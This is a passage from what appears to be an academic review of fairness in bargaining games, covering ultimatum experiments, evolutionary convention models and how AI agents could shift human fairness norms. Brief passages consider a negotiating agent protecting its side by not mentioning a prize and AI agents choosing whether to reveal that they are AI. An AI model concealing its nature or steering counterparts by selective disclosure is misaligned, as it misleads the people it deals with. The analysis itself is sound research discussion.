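A responder with a = 0 accepts any offer. The threshold is a quarter of the total when a = 0.5 and a third when a = 1. In the ten-dollar game, a responder with a = 1 gets a utility of 3 − (7 − 3) = −1 from accepting 3 dollars, which is less than the 0 from rejecting, while accepting 4 dollars gives 4 − (6 − 4) = 2. The threshold stays below half for any a. If a varies between people, the model can reproduce the main experimental pattern, in which responders accept nearly all equal offers and reject more often as offers shrink.

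For the proposer, the utility of an accepted offer is (1 − s) − b(1 − 2s), which rises with s only if b is greater than 0.5. In that case the proposer offers half, but if b is below 0.5, the proposer offers as little as the responder is likely to accept and gives nothing in the dictator game. A dictator who gives away 20 or 30% fits the model only if b is exactly 0.5, which makes every gift up to half equally good.

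A more serious problem is that the model wrongly predicts that some changes will have no effect. The threshold is a share of the total, so it should be the same for 410 dollars as for 41 cents, but Andersen and colleagues found otherwise. The model also cannot explain why a few responders reject offers of more than half, which Güth and Kocher report in ordinary laboratory experiments as well. In the model, with b below 1, accepting such an offer is always better than getting nothing.

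How people get their roles also affects the division. Güth and Kocher describe experiments in which players bid for the right to be the proposer or the responder. The proposer's role sold for about twice as much as the responder's, and proposers then offered about a third of the money and rarely split it equally. In another experiment, the better performers on a quiz became proposers, and they too were less inclined to share equally. The players who bid for their roles may still have wanted equal returns relative to what each had paid. The formula can account for this only if someone specifies which payments to compare, because a and b do not specify this.

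### Expectations about other people

If people share because of a norm, changing what they expect of others should change what they do even when the payoffs stay the same. Bicchieri and Xiao (2009), in *Do the Right Thing: But Only if Others Do So*, tested this with the dictator game. They gave dictators information suggesting that others had either shared fairly or been selfish, and information about what others thought people ought to do. When the two conflicted, dictators' beliefs about what others did predicted their own choices. Their beliefs about what others approved of had no significant effect once the researchers controlled for beliefs about what others did.

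A fixed dislike of inequality would not produce this result, because the information changed nobody's payoff. Neither would fear of rejection, because the recipient could not reject the offer. The result supports Bicchieri's view that people comply with a norm on the condition that others do, but it also suggests that what people expect others to do influences them more than what they expect others to approve of. Telling people that everyone approves of sharing may therefore achieve little if they can see that few people share.

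Proposers' offers also depend on what responders know. In *Behaving as Expected*, Bicchieri and Chavez (2010) let proposers in an ultimatum game choose a 5–5 split, an 8–2 split in their own favour, or a coin toss between the two. They varied what responders knew about the coin option, and proposers' choices changed accordingly. Proposers and responders largely agreed about which choices were fair. Their later experiment, *Norm Manipulation, Norm Evasion* (2013), found that people who could make an uneven offer without the recipient's knowledge did so even though they knew it was unfair.

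In these cases, proposers seem to care about what responders can reasonably hold against them. Responders may find an 8–2 split acceptable if it results from a fair toss but unacceptable if the proposer chose it deliberately. The inequality-aversion formula treats both cases alike because the money is the same.

### An equilibrium that players have learned

Economists who think of fairness as a habit also ask where the expectations in this account come from. In *Focal Points and Bargaining*, Binmore, Swierzbinski and colleagues (1993) tried to create different fairness habits in the laboratory and see whether they lasted. Groups of 12 students played a version of the ten-dollar game with lottery tickets in place of dollars, and each ticket added one percentage point to the chance of winning 10 dollars. Player I could get at most 10 tickets and player II at most 5. Students changed partners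 after each round and played both roles.

The students first played ten practice rounds against computer-controlled opponents, whose demands gradually approached a division the experimenters had chosen. Depending on the group, this division gave both players equal gains, gave each the same fraction of their maximum (the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution), maximised the product of the gains (the Nash bargaining solution) or maximised their sum (the utilitarian solution). The students then played 40 rounds against one another. The table's last column gives the distance, in tickets, between the division each set of groups practised and the average of those groups' median demands in the last two rounds.

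| Division practised | Tickets for players I and II | Distance at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Equal gains | 4.1 and 4.1 | 2.64 |
| Same fraction of maximum | 6.8 and 3.4 | 0.84 |
| Largest product | 8.4 and 2.9 | 0.13 |
| Largest sum | 9.9 and 2.1 | 1.55 |

Practice could get the students to start close to any of the four divisions. But groups that started at the equal-gains division soon moved away from it, and their median demands ended at about 6.7 for player I and 3.5 for player II. Groups that started at the division with the largest sum also moved away. The other two divisions were much more stable.

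The rules of the game explain the drift. In the ten-dollar game every exact split is an equilibrium, but Binmore and colleagues made the limit on demands gradual, so a pair of demands slightly over it could still succeed, with the chance falling to zero at 10% over. Suppose both players are asking for 4.1 tickets. If player I asks for half a ticket more, the pair is only about 2.5% over, because of the shape of the limit. If player II does so instead, the pair is 10% over and certain to fail. Player I therefore risks less by asking for more, and player II does better to give way. This pressure stops only in the range where the game has its equilibria, which runs from about 6.3 tickets for player I and 3.6 for player II to about 9.3 and 2.5. Both of the longer-lasting divisions lie in that range.

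By the final rounds, a typical player could gain only about a third of a cent by changing their demand. After the game, the students marked on the screen what they considered a fair amount for each player. The median answer in a group followed the group's final demands almost one for one, whichever division it had practised. Individual answers varied much more and were only weakly related to the student's own last demand. Only 35% of the students thought players ought to "play fair" in this situation, while the rest thought it acceptable for players to use whatever bargaining power they had.

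These results are hard to reconcile with a strong dislike of being behind. A player II with a = 1 would prefer no deal to getting 2.9 tickets against 8.4 (2.9 − 5.5 is negative). However, the students took turns in the two roles, so an unequal division in one round did not leave anyone behind for long. Because each student would be player I about half the time, they would average 5.65 tickets per round with the 8.4–2.9 division, compared with 4.1 with equal gains. But the students were not simply moving towards whatever was best for everyone, since they also abandoned the largest sum, which would have given them an average of 6 tickets.

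Binmore and colleagues also acknowledge that their screens may have suggested to the students that they should maximise their winnings. The screens showed everyone's latest demands and, in most sessions, the expected earnings from any demand a student might consider. Groups without the earnings display behaved in much the same way, although the experimenters tested this only with equal gains. The lopsided game is also weak evidence of whether people would abandon an equal split of ten dollars. When the players' positions are the same, equal gains, equal fractions and the largest product all give half each, so the pressure that moved the students would not arise.

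The experiment shows that a group's sense of what is fair can shift to match its behavior within about an hour, at least when people get fast feedback and can adjust their demands in small steps. A responder facing a single ultimatum has no such chance to adjust and may fall back on habits from outside the laboratory, which evolutionary models are meant to explain. Those habits can be slow to fade. In the first ultimatum experiment, proposers offered less in the second session, yet responders still rejected almost a quarter of the offers.

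### Equal chances or equal money

People who all want an equal division may still disagree about what to make equal. Alvin Roth and colleagues studied this with a game in which two players bargain over 100 points. Each point adds one percentage point to a player's chance of winning a cash prize, but the two players' prizes can differ. If the players don't agree before time runs out, both get nothing.

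Suppose one player could win 20 dollars and the other 5. Splitting the points 50–50 gives them equal chances of winning, but expected winnings of 10 dollars and 2.50. To equalise expected winnings at 4 dollars each, the player with the larger prize must get 20 points and the other 80. Both divisions use all the points, and each player can describe the one they prefer as equal.

Isoni and colleagues review bargaining experiments in which players divided points that gave them chances to win prizes. When players knew only their own prize, they commonly split the points equally. When both knew both prizes, they often agreed on a division that equalised expected money. In another version, the prizes were chips, and neither player knew how much money the other's chips were worth. Players then tended to equalise expected chips, even though chips mattered to them only because they could be exchanged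 for money.

Roth and Murnighan (1982) varied which players knew both prizes. Agreements stayed near 50–50 when the player with the smaller prize did not know both, and moved towards equal expected money when that player did. This makes sense if the player who benefits from the equal-money rule has to be the one to propose it. The player with the 5-dollar prize gains 30 points by appealing to equal money, but can't make that appeal without knowing that the other player's prize is 20 dollars. The player with the 20-dollar prize has no reason to suggest the rule, even if they know both prizes.

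The Nash bargaining solution predicts a 50–50 split regardless of the prizes, so it does not explain the effect of information. A dislike of inequality can explain part of this effect, because people can respond only to inequality they know about. But that explanation also needs an assumption about whether players compare points, chips or dollars. Isoni and colleagues conclude that equality strongly attracts players in all these games, and that players compromise when two versions of equality conflict.

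### Open bargaining

Schelling expected the cues that work in silent bargaining to work in open bargaining too. He argued that if the players have a known deadline, at the last moment each must make a final demand without time for a reply. They are then bargaining silently, and if both can foresee which outcome would stand out, they should expect that outcome from the start.

Isoni and colleagues tested this in 2014 with the open version of the disc game. Players' first priority was to use all the money, followed by equality and then nearness, so labels had much less influence than Schelling expected. If the discs were worth 5, 5 and 1, for example, players with these priorities would claim all three and divide the money 6–5, while players who put equality first would leave the smallest disc unclaimed.

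Players who cannot communicate do not always have the same priorities as players who can. In the pie experiment, for example, most chose an equal split over a larger total because they had no way to agree on who would receive the extra money. Exchanging proposals removes much of that problem, so people can pursue the whole sum and settle the inequality afterwards.

### Predicting which rule people will apply

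An agent bargaining with a person therefore needs more than a general estimate of how much people value fairness. In the lottery game, it would have to know whether the person thinks in points, chips or dollars. Even if it knew both prizes itself, it would also have to know whether the person did. The agent can expect a person with the 5-dollar prize to demand about 50 points if they know only that prize, but the demand may be closer to 80 if they know both.

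The agent would also need to know how the two sides came to their positions. A person may accept a third of the money if they believe the agent's principal earned or paid for the stronger position, but expect half if they believe it was a windfall. Recent experience matters too, since the students in Binmore's groups came to regard very different divisions as fair after 50 rounds. Where the person comes from provides some information, but comparisons of Japan and the United States conflict, so the agent should not treat nationality as a reliable guide to an individual's threshold.

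The agent controls some of these facts. An agent acting for the player with the 20-dollar prize could protect a 50–50 split by not mentioning the prize, while the other player's agent would do well to ask about it. Isoni and colleagues raise the possibility that sophisticated players will steer bargaining towards the cues that favour them, but leave it to future research.

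## How fairness conventions evolve, and how AI agents could shift them

The students in Binmore's groups settled on a convention within an hour, but the experimenters had chosen each group's starting division. Researchers use evolutionary models to study what happens when nobody chooses the starting point. A large population plays a bargaining game repeatedly, people gradually adopt strategies that have worked well, and the modeller records where the population settles. The people in these models need no sense of fairness, and in the simplest models they don't think about what their partner will do.

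### Copying what pays

Game theorists call the most widely studied rule for this process the replicator dynamics. In each generation, the share of the population using a strategy changes as follows:

new share = old share × (average payoff of the strategy / average payoff in the population).

If a strategy earns 10% more than average, its share of the population grows by 10%. This rule comes from biology, where payoffs stand for offspring, but the philosopher Skyrms defends it in *Reply to critics* (1999) as a model of people imitating one another.

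Skyrms studied a version of the ten-dollar game with only three possible demands: 1/3 of the money, 1/2 or 2/3. Call the players who make these demands modest, fair and greedy. Players meet at random, and they get what they ask for only if their two demands fit within the total. Let x be the share of modest players in the population and z the share of greedy ones. Then:

- a modest player always gets 1/3, because a demand of 1/3 is compatible with any other;
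- a fair player gets 1/2 unless the partner is greedy, which averages (1 − z)/2;
- a greedy player gets 2/3, but only from modest partners, which averages 2x/3.

If nearly everyone is fair, fair players earn almost 1/2, modest players earn 1/3 and greedy players earn almost nothing. Any small group of newcomers who demand a different share will shrink, so the equal split is stable.

But a population that is half modest and half greedy is stable too. Both types earn 1/3 on average. A fair newcomer gets 1/2 from the modest half and nothing from the greedy half, for an average of 1/4, and so dies out. If greedy players become more common, they meet each other more often, earn less than 1/3 and shrink back. Everyone does worse than in a fair population, where each player would get 1/2, because two greedy players get nothing in a quarter of the meetings and two modest players leave a third of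 the money unclaimed in another quarter.

The outcome depends on the initial mix of players. With equal numbers of each type, modest and fair players earn 1/3 and greedy players earn 2/9. After one generation, 37.5% are modest, 37.5% are fair and 25% are greedy. Fair players now do better because they meet fewer greedy ones, and after another generation they make up 43% of the population. Eventually they take over completely. If the population instead starts with 45% modest, 10% fair and 45% greedy players, the fair ones earn only 0.275 and die out.

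Alexander and Skyrms (1999), in *Bargaining with Neighbors*, ran the replicator dynamics from 100,000 random starting points to estimate how often each outcome occurs when two players divide ten dimes. In each stable mixture of modest and greedy players, the modest players always get what they demand and the greedy players average the same amount, so the average payoff equals the lower demand.

| Demands that survived | Runs | Average payoff in dimes |
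|---|---|---|
| Only 5 | 62,209 | 5 |
| 4 and 6 | 27,469 | 4 |
| 3 and 7 | 8,801 | 3 |
| 2 and 8 | 1,483 | 2 |
| 1 and 9 | 38 | 1 |

Between 57% and 63% of starting points led to the equal split, and dividing the money into larger or smaller units made little difference. That outcome is therefore more likely than not, but this hardly explains why people in the laboratory choose it so consistently when their positions are the same.

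### Dealing with neighbours

Alexander and Skyrms got a much stronger result by changing who bargains with whom. They placed 10,000 players on a square grid. Each player bargained with its eight neighbours, then copied the most successful one if that neighbour had earned more than it had. The equal split took over in more than 99.5% of runs, after about 16 generations on average, compared with 46 under the replicator dynamics. It failed only in runs that began with fewer than 17 players demanding half.

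Suppose a patch of fair players borders a mixture of players demanding 4 and 6. A fair player one row inside the patch deals only with other fair players and earns 8 × 5 = 40 dimes. A player demanding 6 just across the border earns nothing from its three fair neighbours, because their demands are incompatible with its own. Even if its other five neighbours all demand 4, it earns only 5 × 6 = 30, while the fair players facing it earn 35. The players along the border therefore copy the fair demand, and the patch grows.

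A more extreme demand can spread for a while. A player demanding 9 who has five neighbours demanding 1 earns 45, more than anyone nearby, so all its neighbours copy it. But the greedy players are now clustered together and get nothing from each other, and the fair demand soon starts spreading again.

Having fixed neighbours matters more than the copying rule. When Alexander and Skyrms kept the rule but gave each player eight new random partners every generation, the equal split won only about 68% of the time. On the grid, players with the same strategy end up next to each other, which helps those who demand half and hurts those who demand more.

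### Best replies to a remembered past

In other models, people reason a little. In Young (1993), *The Evolution of Conventions*, each player chooses the best reply to an incomplete sample of what others have done in the past, but occasionally makes a mistake. A run of mistakes can dislodge any convention, so none lasts forever. But when mistakes are very rare, the population typically spends almost all its time in one equilibrium, which game theorists call stochastically stable.

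*The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model* (Axtell, Epstein and Young, 2000) uses a version in which players can demand 30%, 50% or 70% of the total. Each player remembers the demands of its last m opponents and expects the next opponent to behave like them. With a small probability ε, a player ignores its memory and picks a demand at random.

This process favours the equal split because, under an unequal one, the side with the larger share has more to lose when a deal fails, so fewer mistakes are enough to make it compromise. Suppose buyers and sellers all demand 50, but some sellers mistakenly demand 70. If a share p of the demands a buyer remembers are for 70, the buyer expects 50(1 − p) from demanding 50 and a sure 30 from giving way, and so gives way only if p is above 40%. Now suppose the convention gives sellers 70 and buyers 30, but some buyers mistakenly demand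 50. If a share p of the demands a seller remembers are for 50, the seller expects 70(1 − p) from demanding 70 and a sure 50 from settling for half, and so gives way once p exceeds 2/7, or about 29%.

This argument assumes that the two sides are alike. In *The Evolution of Social Norms* (Young, 2015), a group whose members see only small samples of past bargaining can expect a smaller share, other things being equal. Hearing of a single high demand is more likely to lower someone's expectations if they know of only two earlier deals than if they know of ten. By the same logic, an AI agent that draws on thousands of past deals would have an advantage over people who remember a handful.

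A population can also take a very long time to reach the convention that Young's theory predicts. Suppose a population of 10,000 has settled into the mixture of players demanding 4 and 6 dimes. Alexander and Skyrms calculate that 1,334 of the players demanding 6 would have to try demanding 5 at the same moment to tip the population towards the equal split. Axtell and colleagues found a similar problem in a society whose members alternated between demanding 30 and 70 rather than compromising. Ten agents with a memory of 13 deals and an error rate of 10% took more than 100,000 periods on average to reach the equal split, and the time grew exponentially with memory and population size. Young's theory may therefore correctly identify the most durable convention without explaining the one that people have now.

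### How strict responders survive

In the ultimatum game, imitation works against fairness. A lenient responder, who accepts 1 dollar out of 10, never earns less than a strict one who insists on 5, and earns more whenever somebody offers 1. People therefore copy the lenient responders, and proposers start making low offers.

Nowak, Page and Sigmund showed in *Fairness versus reason in the ultimatum game* (2000) that reputation can reverse this. If proposers can find out what a responder has accepted before, a responder who has refused small offers will receive larger ones. Suppose proposers offer 5 dollars to responders they know to be strict and 1 dollar to everyone else, and let w be the probability that they know. A strict responder then averages 5w dollars and a lenient one gets 1 dollar, so in this simple case strict responders earn more if w is above 20%.

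Gale, Binmore and Samuelson's trial-and-error account of the ultimatum game, discussed earlier, explains generous offers without relying on reputation. It relies on noise, meaning that people sometimes experiment or make mistakes. In the two-offer version of the game, an offer of 1 dollar earns the proposer 9 dollars from a lenient responder and nothing from a strict one, so an offer of 5 dollars earns more on average once more than 4/9 of responders (44%) are strict. If responders who experiment pick a threshold at random, their experiments push the share of strict responders towards 50%. Learning pushes it back down only weakly while low offers are rare, so noise can keep the share above 4/9.

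The balance depends on responders being noisier than proposers. Gale and colleagues argued that they would be, because a wrong choice usually costs them less. A responder who refuses 1 dollar loses only that dollar, while a proposer who offers 1 dollar to a strict responder loses the 5 dollars they would have kept by making a fair offer.

### Conditional strategies and visible groups

D'Arms, Batterman and Górny objected in 1998 that Skyrms's results depend on which strategies the modeller allows. In the half-modest, half-greedy population, for example, a newcomer who could tell the two types apart could demand 2/3 from modest players and 1/3 from greedy ones. The newcomer would average 1/2 while everyone else averaged 1/3, so the mixture would no longer be stable. Skyrms's model excludes this strategy because it allows only three fixed demands.

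People can often tell which group someone belongs to. Axtell and colleagues gave half their agents a dark tag and half a light one. The tags had no effect on ability or payoffs, but agents remembered each opponent's tag and formed separate expectations about the two groups. In one run with 100 agents and random starting memories, equal division soon prevailed everywhere. In another, after 225 periods, agents divided equally within their own group, but dark agents demanded 70 from light ones, who settled for 30. In a third run, dark agents again dominated, and light agents also failed to agree among themselves.

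Without tags, agents following a 70–30 convention can't tell who gets the 70. Tags settle this, as the shared coin did for the concert-goers, but they always favour the same side. Light agents come to expect dark ones to insist on the 70, and dark agents come to expect light ones to give way.

Chance alone takes a long time to undo this. These agents remembered 20 deals, recorded each group's demands separately, and chose at random 20% of the time. Suppose a dark agent's memory holds 20 deals with light agents. To prefer asking for 50, it would have to remember at least six light agents asking for 50 by mistake, but on average it remembers only about 1.3. This would also have to happen to many dark agents at around the same time. Axtell and colleagues found such changes too rare to study systematically, even in much smaller populations, although equal division is the stochastically stable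 outcome.

In *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair*, O'Connor (2022) describes how unequal conventions often emerge in models with groups, so equal division is no longer the expected result. This undermines the evolutionary case for fairness. Unequal power can add to the problem. In *Power by Association*, LaCroix and O'Connor model groups in which most individuals are alike, and find that people who don't lack power themselves can still end up with less because of their group.

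It is less clear how often groups would create such conventions from nothing. In *Persistence of discrimination*, Weisbuch (2018) rebuilt the model of Axtell and colleagues and gave the agents more elaborate reasoning. His version predicts that existing biases strengthen and persist, not that classes emerge among equals. Either result matters for a population that includes AI agents, because "human" and "AI" could serve as tags just as well as dark and light.

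### AI agents with fixed rules

*Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI agents could push people towards fairness in the ultimatum game. The model has 100 human proposers and 100 human responders, who never swap roles. They play the two-offer game with a total of 1, so offers are either 0.5 or 0.1 and responders are either strict or lenient. The researchers then add AI proposers that always offer 0.5 and AI responders that always refuse 0.1.

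The humans learn by imitation. From time to time, one person compares their average payoff, π_A, with the payoff π_B of a randomly chosen role model in the same role, who may be a human or an AI agent. The person copies the role model with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(π_B − π_A))).

The strength of selection, β, determines how much payoffs influence copying. If the role model earns 0.1 more, a person copies them just over half the time when β = 0.1 and more than 99.99% of the time when β = 100. On rare occasions someone switches strategy at random, and the researchers calculate how much time the population spends in each state over the long run.

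When selection was weak, a single AI responder was enough to make fairness prevail among both human proposers and human responders. Under strong selection (β = 100), it took at least 58. AI proposers were less effective. At best, they led human proposers to make fair offers but did not make human responders strict, and at β = 100 they had no effect on either group.

The difference comes from the payoffs. A generous AI proposer gives 0.5 to strict and lenient responders alike, so it gives responders no reason to become strict. Adding generous AI proposers also doesn't change what human proposers earn, which is 0.9 from a low offer and 0.5 from a fair one as long as human responders are lenient. But adding strict AI responders makes low offers less profitable. With M strict AI responders and 100 lenient human responders, a low offer earns 0.9 × 100/(100 + M) on average.

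The last step to full fairness depends less on payoffs. Once every proposer offers 0.5, strict and lenient responders earn the same, and people become strict only because they happen to copy strict responders, including AI agents whose strategy is fixed. Song and colleagues connect their result to people's dislike of earning less than others, but the humans in the model have no such dislike and respond only to money.

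The figure of 58 is hard to reconcile with these payoffs. When all human responders are lenient and there are 58 AI responders, a low offer still earns 0.57, while a fair one earns 0.5. Fair offers earn more only when there are more than 80 AI responders. With fewer, people can leave the unfair state only by repeatedly imitating less successful players, which is extremely unlikely when β is 100. The advantage of strict responders over generous proposers is therefore more credible than the exact number needed.

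### AI agents that predict thresholds

Song and colleagues also tried AI proposers that know in advance what each responder will accept, and that offer 0.5 to strict responders and 0.1 to lenient ones. People then receive more if they become strict, an incentive that unconditional generosity doesn't give them. The reputation model creates the same incentive, but uses a responder's history instead of an AI agent's prediction.

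Song and colleagues report that at β = 100, about 8 of these agents were enough to make fairness dominant. This number also looks low. When all human proposers make low offers and there are 8 predicting agents, a strict responder earns an average of 0.5 × 8/108, or about 0.04, while a lenient one earns 0.1. Strict responders earn more only when there are more than 25 predicting agents. That is still far fewer than the 80 fixed responders needed to make fair offers profitable, so the payoffs support the ranking.

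The researchers also varied the payoffs, the strength of selection and the number of agents. Full fairness dominated in about 88% of the settings with fixed AI agents and about 50% of those with predicting ones. The tests with fixed agents combined up to 100 AI proposers with up to 100 AI responders, while the tests with predicting agents included AI proposers but no AI responders, so the higher percentage doesn't mean that the fixed agents were more reliable.

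An earlier model shows how prediction can go wrong. In Cimpeanu and Stewart (2023), *Fairness and Deception in Human Interactions with Artificial Agents*, people play both roles and can choose any offer and any threshold. They initially can't tell who is an AI agent, so they treat everyone the same. An AI agent tries to infer each person's threshold and offers exactly that amount, which rewards people for being stricter. When it receives an offer p, it accepts with probability

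f(p) = 1 / (1 + e^(θ(p_c − p))).

Here p_c is the offer it accepts half the time, and θ determines how sharply acceptance rises around that point.

The population can end up in one of three states. In the first, people converge on a level of fairness set by the AI agents. In the second, offers and thresholds fall to zero, as they would without AI agents. In the third, people reach agreements with AI agents but not with each other.

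The third state arises because people adapt their offers and their thresholds to different features of the AI agents. With p_c = 0.25 and θ = 10, for example, a person earns the most from AI agents by offering about 41%. But people's thresholds rise to 50%, the highest level the model allows, because AI agents match whatever threshold they detect. People then refuse each other's offers of 41%. If one meeting in ten involves an AI agent, the other nine produce nothing. No one can fix this with a small change, because other people still refuse an offer of 42%, and lowering one's threshold to 49% only brings worse offers from AI agents.

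In simulations, a substantial share of the starting points led to each of the three states. Cimpeanu and Stewart found that AI agents could avoid the third state if p_c was 0.5, because people then do best to offer AI agents at least half, which other people will also accept. When p_c is 0.25, the "successful" nudging in the first state brings people to offers of only a little over a quarter.

The sharpness of the rule involves a trade-off. With p_c = 0.25 and one meeting in ten involving an AI agent, nudging can succeed only if θ is roughly 50 or more, so that the AI agent refuses nearly every offer below 20% and accepts nearly every offer above 30%. But such a sharp rule barely benefits someone who raises their offer from zero to 1 or 2%, so it does little to help a population that is already unfair. With θ = 10, small increases are worthwhile, but AI agents would have to take part in about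 62% of a person's meetings to be sure of ending the unfair state.

Cimpeanu and Stewart then considered whether AI agents should reveal that they are AI, if people change their offers and thresholds when they know. For a given person, the AI agent earns the most by either always revealing itself or never doing so. Revealing itself often earns it more, provided that people don't react too strongly and that it can then estimate their thresholds more accurately. Without that gain in accuracy, it has little reason to reveal itself. They also studied a repeated game in which players decide whether to give up some of their own payoff to help each other. In that game, an AI agent that revealed itself usually had a harder time finding a strategy that people would accept.

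### Whether people learn this way

Both models assume that people can see which strategies others use and how well those strategies do. People may be able to see offers, but they can't see the lowest offer a responder would accept. Someone who watches a responder accept 5 dollars can't tell whether the responder would also have accepted 1. Song and colleagues also assume that people copy AI agents as readily as they copy other people, but someone may see a program's refusals as a fixed rule to work around rather than an example to follow.

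Both models also make strong assumptions about prediction. Song and colleagues give their predicting agents perfect knowledge of what each responder will accept. Cimpeanu and Stewart allow for errors, but assume that AI agents can infer individual strategies and that the agents' designers know how people learn. Neither model lets people mislead the AI agents. A person who realised that an AI agent was estimating their threshold could refuse a few acceptable offers to get better ones later. In *Clever Agents in Young's Evolutionary Bargaining Model*, Sáez-Martí and Weibull (1999) studied players who anticipate the other side's best reply instead of just reacting to the past, and found that this gives them an advantage in some cases.

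In an experiment by Gallo (2014), which Young describes, six people acted as buyers and repeatedly played the demand game against a computerised seller. Each buyer and the seller had 17 units to divide, which made an equal split impossible. As the buyers knew, the seller usually chose the best reply to a sample of their recent demands, and demanded a random amount 5% of the time. Before each demand, buyers saw some of the demands the seller had recently made of others in their network. In 11 of 13 trials, at least five of the six buyers came to demand the same amount for four rounds in a row, after 33 rounds on average.

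Those conventions gave the buyers between 9 and 14 of the 17 units, always more than half. The buyers may have learned that a seller that adapts to their demands will eventually give way if they keep asking for more. They also did better when they had more information. Groups in which every buyer had four contacts demanded about 10% more than groups in which five of the six buyers had only one, as Young's theory predicts. So people can form a convention with a program fairly quickly, but if the program only adapts to them, the convention need not be equal.

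## When the parties hold different ideas of fairness

A convention that works inside one group can fail when the group's members deal with outsiders, as it did for the mixed pairs of Indian and American players in Jackson and Xing's experiment. Companies that train negotiating agents separately could have the same problem, even if each wants its agent to be fair. Stastny and colleagues illustrate this with a lopsided version of the game Bach or Stravinsky.

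| Lopsided Bach or Stravinsky | Column agent: Bach | Column agent: Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Row agent: Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Row agent: Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Matching on Bach and matching on Stravinsky are both efficient equilibria. Bach produces the larger total payoff, while Stravinsky gives both agents the same payoff, so a designer could defend either one as fair.

### Four welfare functions

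A welfare function is a formula that ranks outcomes for the group as a whole. Let V₁ and V₂ be the two agents' expected payoffs, and let d₁ and d₂ be what they get if they fail to agree (here 0). Let M₁ and M₂ be the most that each agent could get from any agreement (here 4 and 2). Four rules are common:

- The utilitarian rule maximises V₁ + V₂.
- The egalitarian rule picks the efficient outcome with the largest value of min(V₁ − d₁, V₂ − d₂), which is the gain of whichever agent gains less.
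- The Nash rule maximises (V₁ − d₁) × (V₂ − d₂).
- The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule picks the efficient outcome that brings (V₁ − d₁)/(V₂ − d₂) as close as possible to (M₁ − d₁)/(M₂ − d₂). If the two ratios are equal, both agents get the same fraction of their maximum gain.

Suppose both agents can see a coin that lands on Bach with probability p, and both follow the result. The row agent's expected payoff is then 4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 2p, and the column agent's is p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − p.

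The utilitarian rule maximizes the sum of the payoffs, 4 + p, so it always selects Bach. The egalitarian rule maximizes the smaller payoff, 2 − p, so it always selects Stravinsky. The Nash rule maximizes the product, (2 + 2p)(2 − p), which is 4 at either concert and peaks at 4.5 when p = 1/2. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives the row agent twice as much as the column agent because the row agent's maximum payoff is twice as high. Solving 2 + 2p = 2(2 − p) again gives p = 1/2. So the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules both select a fair coin flip, with expected payoffs of 3 for the row agent and 1.5 for the column agent.

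All four rules select efficient outcomes and are impartial, meaning that swapping the players' names does not change the ranking. These two properties alone exclude some equilibria. Stastny and colleagues give the example of a game with equilibrium payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11). An impartial rule must rank (1, 11) level with (11, 1), and both players would prefer (15, 10) to (11, 1), so no rule with both properties can choose (1, 11).

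Other properties separate the rules from one another.

| Rule | Payoffs it selects here | Ignores the units of each agent's payoffs | Ignores the loss of options it did not choose | Improved options never hurt anyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 4, 1 | No | Yes | No |
| Egalitarian | 2, 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nash | 3, 1.5 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 3, 1.5 | Yes | No | Only if each agent's maximum stays the same |

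The property concerning units matters to anyone who doubts that we can compare one party's satisfaction with another's. If we double the column agent's payoffs, as if counting them in half-dollars, the payoffs from the two matches become (4, 2) and (2, 4). The utilitarian rule now ranks the two concerts equally, and the egalitarian rule switches to the fair coin. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules still select the coin. The rescaled game is symmetric, so the original is lopsided only if a unit of payoff means the same thing for both agents.

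Suppose the agents can no longer reach any agreement worth more than 3 to the row agent. The fair coin is still available, and the Nash rule still selects it. But the row agent's maximum has fallen from 4 to 3, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule now gives the agents about 2.57 and 1.71.

Finally, suppose that meeting at Bach was originally worth 2.5 to the row agent. The utilitarian and Nash rules would both have chosen Stravinsky, which gives the column agent 2. Raising the 2.5 to 4 doesn't change what either meeting place is worth to the column agent, but its payoff falls to 1 under the utilitarian rule and 1.5 under the Nash rule. Stastny and colleagues list the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule as free of this problem, but here that rule would also lower the column agent's payoff, from about 1.71 to 1.5. The rule guarantees that nobody loses from an improvement only when the improvement leaves both agents'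 maximum payoffs unchanged.

No rule in the table has every property, so designers have to decide which properties to give up. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026), for example, uses the Nash rule as the benchmark for AI intermediaries in areas such as supply contracts and radio spectrum allocation. An agent built on the Nash rule still has to deal with agents whose designers chose other rules.

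### How two fair agents can get nothing

If the row agent follows the utilitarian rule and the column agent follows the egalitarian rule, the row agent goes to Bach, the column agent goes to Stravinsky, and both get nothing. Each rule happens to favour the agent that uses it, but selfishness isn't the cause. If the agents exchange rules, each goes to the concert that is better for the other, and both still get nothing. Stastny and colleagues call it normative disagreement when parties fail to agree because they use different but defensible rules to select outcomes.

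A smaller difference between rules can also prevent cooperation. Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, points out that cooperation can fail between a party that follows the Nash rule and one that follows the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, even if each knows the other's payoffs. The two rules give the same answer for the concerts but different answers for the lottery game that Binmore and colleagues gave their students. If player I followed the Nash rule and player II the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, they would ask for 8.4 and 3.4 tickets, which together exceed the limit.

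In principle, the problem does not arise in symmetric games such as the original Bach or Stravinsky, because all four rules select the fair coin. But designers still have to make their agents use it. Stastny and colleagues expect that an unmodified version of one of the learning algorithms they tested would mismatch even in the symmetric game.

### Agents trained apart

Stastny and colleagues were looking for a weakness in how researchers test cooperation. Most research on cooperation between learning agents used games like the prisoner's dilemma, which have one obvious cooperative outcome. They compared two such games with two that have several:

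- In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the cooperative outcome is for neither agent to betray the other.
- In the Coin Game, a red and a blue agent move around a grid collecting coins. An agent earns 1 for any coin but loses 2 when the other takes a coin of its colour, so the cooperative outcome is for each to collect only its own.
- The lopsided Bach or Stravinsky game, played repeatedly, has the two efficient matches in the table above.
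- In a lopsided Coin Game, the agents can collect a "cooperation coin" only by moving onto it together, and one agent benefits from it more than the other. Each "disagreement coin" is available only to the agent of its colour. Always taking the cooperation coin maximises the sum, while a rule that values equality lets the disadvantaged agent take a disagreement coin from time to time.

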